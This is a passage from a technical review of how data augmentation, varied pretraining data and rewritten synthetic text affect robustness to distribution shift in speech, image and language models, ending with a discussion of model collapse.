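Labelled speech from the target language probably matters much more than either method. In the original zero-shot tests, a Whisper model of about the same size had a 60.3% error rate on Arabic, compared with 20.4% for the model fine-tuned without augmentation. The figures may come from different versions of Common Voice and different scoring rules, but augmentation changed the error rate by little more than one percentage point.

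When Narayanan and colleagues fine-tuned their 162,000-hour model on just 10 hours of telephone conversations, its error rate on such calls fell from 20.9% to 13.2%, slightly lower than that of a new model trained on 700 hours. But fine-tuning on a single source made the model worse on the others. Training on the telephone data together with the original data largely avoided this, much as replay does for language models.

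### Current recognisers

Augmentation is still common in speech recognition. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecAugment as a standard part of training, and Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli call it the dominant method. The large systems they list as using it are Whisper and Qwen-Audio, Alibaba's model for speech and other sounds. Both systems date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how companies train their newest recognisers.

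Some newer methods cannot work without augmentation. *DASH* (2026) trains a model to form similar representations of clean and distorted versions of the same recording. SpecAugment combined with added noise worked best overall. Adding simulated echo to that combination made the results slightly worse, possibly because too much distortion obscured the differences between speech sounds.

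## Does language follow the pattern found in vision?

A well-known finding about image classifiers is that varied training data improves robustness more than engineered transformations, such as added noise or artistic filters. Much of the evidence from language shows the same pattern. But the finding needs qualifying even for images, because augmentation helps a good deal with some natural shifts, and varied data helps partly because it includes images in the same style as the test images.

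### Where the finding comes from

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 with ordinary ImageNet training, 86 with a method meant to add robustness (such as augmentation), and 30 trained on much more data. On a plot of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the set of new photographs, against accuracy on ImageNet, the ordinary models fell almost exactly on one line. Most of the robustness methods left models on or near that line. The correlation between effective robustness to artificially corrupted images and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24.

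Extra data was the main exception, but the gains were small. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and one trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A model trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was slightly below zero. Shrinking the ImageNet training set by a factor of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so more images of the same kind don't seem to increase it. Taori and colleagues caution that size might still matter for datasets larger than ImageNet.

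Much larger gains came in 2021 with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. Typical ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated the cause in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

To test the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A CLIP model trained with this text was no more robust than a classifier trained on the labels of the same photographs, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. They then trained a model with almost no language on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does add robustness. The model learned from the images alone, then from simple labels, which they assigned when a caption contained the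 name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the same collection.

Better prompts didn't explain CLIP's robustness either, and neither did its contrastive loss, which trains a model to represent matching pairs similarly and other pairs differently. Fang and colleagues cited the earlier experiments with smaller training sets to rule out dataset size. That left the training distribution as the cause.

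They describe CLIP's training distribution as more diverse, but they compared whole datasets and didn't vary diversity alone. They also used ImageNet as the reference test, which favours models trained on other data.

### What kind of variety helps?

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues changed one property of the pretraining data at a time. They pretrained classifiers mainly on ImageNet or iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on iWildCam, about 130,000 pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and tested them on pictures from cameras in other places.

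| Property | Change | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Fewer images, down to 5,000 | Fell to about the level without pretraining |
| Detail of labels | 1,000 classes merged into 232, then as few as 5 | Fell slightly, then further |
| Subject | Animals or inanimate objects | About the same |
| Variety within classes | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each class | About the same |
| Source | ImageNet, iNaturalist or computer-generated fractals | Similar for the first two, much lower for fractals |

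Even 25,000 images, about a fifth as many as in the fine-tuning set, gave a clear benefit. Having four times as many classes with a quarter as many images in each made no difference.

The effect of pretraining quantity need not contradict Taori and colleagues' result, because the two experiments shrank different datasets. Taori and colleagues shrank the training set for the task itself, which lowered accuracy on both the original and the shifted test. Ramanujan and colleagues kept that set fixed and shrank only the pretraining set. The benefit of quantity also levelled off, since CLIP models pretrained on 400 million images fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million.

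The result for variety is harder to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' conclusion. One possible reason is that the changes were modest. A set with four kinds of dog instead of twelve still contains ordinary photographs, and the results with fractals show that a larger difference in appearance matters. Most of the experiments also used a single fine-tuning task. Ramanujan and colleagues note that pretraining doesn't give the same advantage on some other datasets, including one of satellite images.

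Alternatively, varied data may help mainly by covering the test domain. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested a narrow version of this idea in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* Their training set combined ImageNet with about 200 million captioned images from LAION, an open web collection. For each test sketch, they removed every training image that was more similar to the sketch than any ImageNet image was.

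Removing 8.3 million close matches lowered accuracy on sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. It would have fallen to about 14% if it had followed the ImageNet trend. Close matches therefore couldn't explain most of CLIP's advantage. But the procedure could remove sketches of dogs and leave sketches of other animals, from which a model could still learn what sketches look like.

The follow-up removed the whole style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other "renditions" had remained in the earlier training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and used these to build new training sets. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the tests. These are CLIP's accuracies after training on 57 million images:

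| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained only on photographs was the best at recognising photographs, so its low score on renditions can't be explained by generally worse training data. It also trailed a model trained on a random sample by about the same amount for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. This suggests that larger datasets wouldn't remove the problem, although companies train on far more than 57 million images.

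Training on more photographs still helped a little with renditions, since a model then needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. This resembles the finding that RoBERTa models pretrained on more text needed fewer counterexamples to abandon a superficial rule.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. Their failure rates on a set of artistic renditions ranged only from 6.3% to 9.5%, which the paper interprets as a sign that the ability to recognize renditions depends little on the training data. Another explanation, suggested by the 2024 experiment, is that all four datasets probably contained plenty of renditions. The paper also found that careful data selection mattered more than volume across a range of attacks.

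### Where augmentation helps image models

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the claim that augmentation doesn't help with natural shifts. They collected ImageNet-R, 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and embroidery. They tested two elaborate kinds of augmentation on it. AugMix combines random simple edits, while DeepAugment passes each photograph through an image-processing network after randomly distorting the network's workings. The table shows error rates, so lower is better:

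| Model | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| With pretraining on about 10 times as many labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| With speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| With AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger model | 6.8 | 58.7 |

The two augmentations together reduced the error rate on renditions by 10.7 points, while pretraining reduced it by only 1.1. The pretraining images came from the full ImageNet collection, whose makers had tried to exclude renditions. A larger model pretrained on a billion Instagram images had an error rate of 24.2%, compared with 57.5% without that pretraining. Instagram contains many renditions, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a real distribution shift for this model.

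Taori and colleagues later analysed the same test and found effective robustness of up to 29.1 points from extra data and 11.2 from the combined augmentations. The two groups therefore agree that both approaches can help with renditions, and differ mainly in how far they extend their conclusions to other kinds of shift.

Image classifiers rely heavily on texture. Renditions change the texture of objects, and these augmentations distort it in the training images. In this way the augmentations are more like edited film reviews than paraphrases, because they weaken a particular cue that fails on the test data. Augmentation did little when the shift did not involve texture. A classifier trained on North American shopfronts had an error rate of 27.2% on similar images and 56.7% on French ones, and the best augmentation lowered the error rate on French images only to 55.4%. On clothing photographs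 with changes in viewpoint, size and zoom, the gains from both augmentation and pretraining were mostly no larger than expected from the gains on in-distribution images.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, studied pretraining and augmentation together in 1,330 models. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models on five datasets. Their augmentations included mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. These are some of the scores under distribution shift:

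| Test | Usual model, no augmentation | Usual model, best augmentation | Seven pretrained models, standard augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 70.8 | 92.7 | 85.5 to 93.9 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 34.8 | 39.0 | 34.5 to 39.1 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 32.0 | 32.8 | 28.4 to 40.9 |

Augmentation made a large difference for tissue slides, which hospitals collect and process in different ways. It barely helped with wildlife camera photos, where the choice of pretrained model mattered much more. A model pretrained to fill in hidden patches of an image, much as BERT fills in hidden words, did well on tissue slides and satellite images but had the lowest score on the wildlife photos.

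With a suitable pretrained model, augmentation matched or beat the best earlier results on all five datasets. CORAL trains a model to produce similar features for different groups of images. Adding it to augmentation improved the results slightly on four of the five datasets.

### Where language agrees

In question answering, too, labelled data from other sources improved robustness more than generic augmentation did. RoBERTa's robustness fits the same pattern, although the effect of the variety of its pretraining data can't be separated from the effect of the quantity.

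Test overlap is also a problem in language, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results suggest that deleting near duplicates isn't enough. A comparable language experiment could pretrain a large model on web text without any reviews and then test it on reviews. The experiment with a small model trained on children's stories without misspellings was similar, but stories are far less varied than the web.

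Generic robustness methods are weak in both fields, as Awadalla and colleagues found for question answering. Taori and colleagues cite Belinkov and Bisk, who found that robustness to artificial word substitutions transferred only partly to natural ones. Augmentation has worked better when it targets a known weakness, such as reliance on texture in vision or on words like "romantic" in language.

Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness in both fields. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effective robustness of image models fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. Question-answering models likewise lost effective robustness as they trained on more SQuAD examples. The decline isn't inevitable, since Ramanujan and colleagues didn't find it on iWildCam.

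*An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Models on Out-of-distribution Generalization* found that small learning rates during fine-tuning were critical for good results on new domains. Smaller updates may keep a model closer to its pretrained state, as the penalty on changes to RoBERTa's weights did.

### Where language differs

The most important difference for augmentation is that developers can usually alter an image more than a text without changing its label. DeepAugment can distort the colours and textures of a photograph of a dog, and the result will usually still show a dog, but a small edit to a text can reverse its label.

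Model size also seemed to affect vision and language models differently. Moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 narrowed the gap between photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 51.9 points, whereas BERT Large was no more robust than BERT Base. This difference now looks less fundamental, since larger language models lost less performance in Calderon and colleagues' later tests. In the ImageNet study, better architectures mostly improved accuracy on shifted data by the amount their higher in-distribution accuracy predicted.

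Larger models may also need more data to become more robust. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Models on Out-of-distribution Generalization* found that model size and dataset size had to increase together to improve results on new domains. BERT Base and BERT Large were pretrained on the same text, which might explain why size helped so little. But the two ResNets were also trained on the same data, so this can't be the whole explanation.

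The relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is less regular in language than in vision. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in their image study that, for language tasks, the first did not straightforwardly predict the second. Question-answering models follow a common trend, but the trend in natural language inference can be V-shaped.

Accuracy on image tests can also depart from a straight line when researchers choose the test items for their difficulty. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 model misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. In language, SWAG, a test of everyday reasoning, also excluded items that were easy for existing models. The best model scored 59% when SWAG appeared, and BERT scored 86% two months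 later. Such tests can exaggerate both how weak models are and how much later models improve.

Time is a larger problem for language, where facts, names and the meaning of cues all change. The shopfront classifier, trained on images from 2019, had an error rate only about one percentage point higher on images from 2018 and half a point higher on images from 2017. The classifier that guessed politicians' parties from their tweets lost almost half its score over five years. The periods and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a shop's appearance usually stays a reliable clue to its type for longer than a political complaint stays a reliable clue to its author's party.

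### Speech

Speech shares features with both images and text. Its input is a continuous signal, which developers can distort without changing the correct transcript. As with images, this augmentation works best when the distortion resembles the distribution shift, as simulated noise did for noisy dictation in Google's experiments.

However, a speech recogniser outputs text, so it must also have learned words and their spellings. It should therefore become less accurate over time in some of the same ways as a language model, although the pronunciation of a new name provides a clue to its spelling.

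Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether CLIP performs well on unusual images because its training data contained similar ones, and the same question also applies to large-scale speech training. Whisper's training audio from the web probably included many of the accents and recording conditions in its tests, so its low error rates don't show how well it would handle unfamiliar ones. Developers could find out by training one model on clear speech from close microphones and another on an equal amount of mixed audio, then testing both on speech recorded with distant microphones.

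## What changes when the pretraining text is itself augmented?

In most of the experiments so far, augmentation changed a task's training set but not the pretraining text. Developers now augment the pretraining text too, mainly because they are running short of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. Some site owners also try to keep their pages out of training data (*It's All Training*, 2026).

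Training on the same text repeatedly helps only for a while. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and measured their loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on unseen text. After too many passes the loss rose, because the models had begun to memorise the training text. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each had its best number of passes.

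### Rewriting web pages

One remedy is to have a language model rewrite existing pages, so that the new model meets the same content in different words. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, call their version WRAP. It has three steps:

1. Take passages of up to 300 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. Longer passages often lost information when rewritten.
2. Ask Mistral 7B, an existing language model, to paraphrase each passage in a chosen style, such as that of Wikipedia or a series of questions and answers.
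3. Pretrain a new model on equal amounts of original and rewritten text. The original half keeps the typos and untidy formatting that the model will meet in use.

They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens each. These are average accuracies without any fine-tuning:

| Original text available | Rewrites added | Eight general tests | Five specialised tests |
|---|---|---|---|
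| 85 billion tokens | No | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| 170 billion tokens | No | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| 85 billion tokens | Yes | 49.4 | 45.5 |

Rewriting the text therefore helped more than doubling it. The largest gain on the general tests was on TruthfulQA, which measures factual accuracy. Maini and colleagues suggest that Mistral corrected some misconceptions while paraphrasing. Without TruthfulQA, the average gain over the first row would be 1.4 points instead of 2.0.

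NVIDIA applied the idea on a much larger scale. For Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, the method depended on the quality of the page. A 12-billion-parameter model rewrote poor pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise. It also turned good pages into question-answer pairs, condensed passages and lists of facts, giving 1.9 trillion generated tokens in all. To test the effect, they trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each:

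| Training text | Average of ten tests | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Web text with poor pages | 52.5 | 48.2 |
| The same, with the poor pages rewritten | 54.0 | 47.1 |
| Good pages repeated eight times, with fewer poor ones | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| The same, with four of the eight repeats replaced by rewrites | 56.7 | 53.6 |

The gains are modest, and the drop on MMLU may mean that rewriting introduced errors. Su and colleagues didn't check whether the rewrites were faithful to the originals.

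*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports larger gains. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 63.7% on fourteen tests after training on a mixture that was 40% rewritten text, compared with 56.6% for ordinary web text and 61.1% for a mixture containing NVIDIA's rewrites. But DatologyAI started from better pages than those in the ordinary web text. In a smaller experiment that controlled for this, a model with a billion parameters scored 45.5% after two passes through 10 billion tokens of good web text, and 49.2% when rewrites of the same pages replaced the second pass. In a related test, training on 20 billion tokens of non-repeated text gave only 46.2%.

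In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the generator that produces the pretraining text. They rewarded it for staying faithful to the source and for producing text that the model being pretrained had yet to learn from. They gave models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text usually recommended for their size. Their method substituted for 3.4 to 5.2 times as much original text as simple repetition did.

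### Changing the exercise on every pass

The other approach leaves the documents alone and changes what the model has to do with them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, combine three changes:

1. They replace a small share of the input tokens with random ones. The model still has to predict the original text.
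2. They reverse half of the passages, with a marker at the start to show the direction.
3. They sometimes ask for a token further ahead. The distance i runs from 1 to 5 with probability proportional to e^(−(i−1)), so the target is the next token 64% of the time and the one after it 23% of the time.

Unlike edits to labelled text, these changes can't make the correct answer wrong, because the target is always the original wording.

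The experiments were small. The model had 150 million parameters and trained on 75 million tokens of filtered web text, about a fortieth of the recommended amount. The table shows the lowest loss on unseen text and the number of passes it took to get there:

| Change | Lowest loss | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% of tokens hidden | 3.910 | 28 |
| 15% of tokens replaced | 3.841 | 28 |
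| Half of passages reversed | 3.910 | 32 |
| Targets up to five tokens ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| 15% replaced and targets ahead | 3.995 | 44 |
| 5% replaced, half reversed and targets ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Heavy noise and distant targets interfered with each other, because a garbled context makes a distant token almost impossible to predict. With lighter noise, all three changes worked together. After a final stage of training with a falling learning rate, the best combination had a loss of 3.792 (perplexity 44), compared with 4.000 (perplexity 55) for unaltered text.

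The evidence from downstream tests is much weaker. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests rose from 41.0% to 42.9%, but random guessing would give 40%. Most of the gain came from COPA, which has only 100 questions. On the other four tests, the average gain was less than half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues consider these scores too noisy to rank the methods.

The baseline may also have been easy to beat. Weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero, is another way to limit memorisation. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.033, but Kim and colleagues found that 0.8 worked best for a model of the same size on 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several independently trained models. They estimate that this approach, taken to its limit, needs about a fifth as much text as the standard one, without any augmentation. Nobody has yet shown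 how much token noise would add to a baseline tuned this well.

### Do these models cope better with unfamiliar text?

None of these studies tests models on text from a later period, or fine-tunes a model on one domain or genre and tests it on another. The average benchmark scores above don't measure the robustness gap, so we don't know how augmenting the pretraining text affects it.

The closest evidence is perplexity on the Pile, a collection of text from sources such as scientific papers, books and forums. Maini and colleagues tested their C4-trained models on 21 parts of it, which they explicitly treated as out-of-distribution. They report an average improvement of more than 10% in the abstract but about 50% in the body of the paper, so the size of the effect is unclear. On scientific papers and a technology forum, perplexity fell to nearly a third.

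Meanwhile, perplexity on C4 itself rose slightly, by less than 1. A model that had become better at everything would have improved there too, so this looks like a real gain on unfamiliar sources. The gain may still come from coverage, since rewrites in question-and-answer form helped with Stack Exchange, a site made up of questions and answers, much as pictures in the right style helped CLIP with paintings and sketches. In a test of four rewriting styles with smaller models, no single style was best for every source, and choosing the best one for each would have lowered perplexity by 16%.

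*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Performance was measured as average loss on fourteen parts of the Pile and a set of Wikipedia articles. With large amounts of training text, a mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. But the web text was unfiltered, so rewriting probably helped partly by cleaning it up. The average also hides any source on which the models got worse.

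Lower perplexity does not always improve performance on a task, as the experiments with Reddit comments showed. Testing whether pretraining with rewrites does so would take fairly little compute. A researcher could fine-tune two existing models, one pretrained with rewrites and one without, on film reviews or news from one source and test both on another.

### New styles, old facts

Rewriting alters training examples, as augmentation does, but the altered text is used for pretraining, so the two are hard to separate. Maini and colleagues pretrained models for about ten passes over a small pool of text and found that adding rewrites gave clearly better perplexity on the Pile than older augmentation methods, which replaced words with synonyms or deleted them at random. Rewriting can change the structure of a passage, for example by turning an article into a dialogue, whereas replacing words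 with synonyms leaves it intact.

The effect of augmentation also depends on when it is applied. Generic paraphrases added little to RoBERTa during fine-tuning, perhaps because pretraining had already exposed it to enough variety. A model still being pretrained on limited text lacks that exposure, which may be why even random token replacement helped in that setting.

Beyond a modest size, larger generators generally don't produce better training text. Kang and colleagues found that rewrites by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model were no better than those by an 8-billion-parameter one, and in *BeyondWeb* the generator with the lowest benchmark scores produced the most useful text. If generators were mainly passing on their own knowledge, larger ones should do better, so these results suggest that the benefit comes largely from presentation. They don't rule out some transfer of knowledge, as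 the TruthfulQA result shows.

Augmented text may help partly by making the model familiar with the format of the tests. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting pages as tables with a question and answer raised the score on SQuAD by 18.7 points over ordinary web text, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 9.3 to 7.7. Format doesn't explain all of the benefit, though, since raising the share of naturally occurring conversational text from under 4% to 50% in *BeyondWeb* added only 0.9 points.

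### What rewriting leaves out

A generator also imposes its own patterns on the text it rewrites. *Recycling the Web* (2025) found fewer distinct pairs of neighbouring words in rewritten text than in the same number of original documents. The developers of a German model rewrote 84 billion tokens and got back 73 billion. *From Data to Device* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the likely loss of colloquial language. That loss might make a model worse at reading text messages but would hardly affect its scores on benchmarks made of exam questions.

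Niklaus and colleagues tested how much original text a model still needs. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on twelve tests, where a good web collection scored 13.8:

| Pages rewritten as | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Lists of common questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
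| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Mixing original text with the rewritten text helped every time, mainly on tests of everyday reasoning. Maini and colleagues saw something similar on the Pile, where leaving out the original text made perplexity much worse on books and philosophy papers. The quality of the original text also matters. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), two rewriting methods that did poorly alone recovered when their output was mixed with carefully selected web text, but random web text was less reliable.

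Variety may even matter more than correctness. When Niklaus and colleagues asked for maths problems, every sampled output from Qwen 3 contained a problem and a solution, while only 68% of those from SmolLM2 had complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites scored higher, averaging 16.6 against 14.5 across the four formats. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, 7,619 of Qwen's began with the same word, whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically to rewrite text, so variety may not be the only reason for the higher scores.

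### Training on generated text again and again

The loss of variety can build up if each new model learns from the output of the last, a process known as model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates it with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times without getting a 2 and then reweights the die to match those rolls, it can no longer land on 2.

An outcome with probability p is absent from n independent samples with probability

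(1 − p)ⁿ.

A given face of a die has a (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, chance of not appearing in ten rolls. A phrase with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing has a 37% chance of being absent from a million samples. A language model still gives a missing phrase some probability, so the loss is more gradual than with the die, but it affects rare expressions first. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) found that models' output became markedly less varied over successive rounds of fine-tuning on generated text.

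How severe model collapse is depends on what else is in the training set. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) distinguishes training only on the previous model's output from training on a mixture that includes real text. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) describes earlier work in which keeping the original human text and adding each generation's output to it greatly reduced the damage. Researchers disagree about whether this prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays it, while *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that the most severe predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions.

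Kang and colleagues tested a single round of training on generated text. Training on rewritten web pages showed no sign of collapse, even though the pages had a slightly narrower vocabulary. Textbooks that a model had written from keywords and outlines did worse. Training on them alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text, and a mixture of two-thirds textbooks also did worse than web text.

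Rewriting should also be safer over many rounds, because each round can start from pages that people wrote. That protection weakens as more of the web comes from language models, since a developer who rewrites recent pages may be using text that an earlier model already rewrote.
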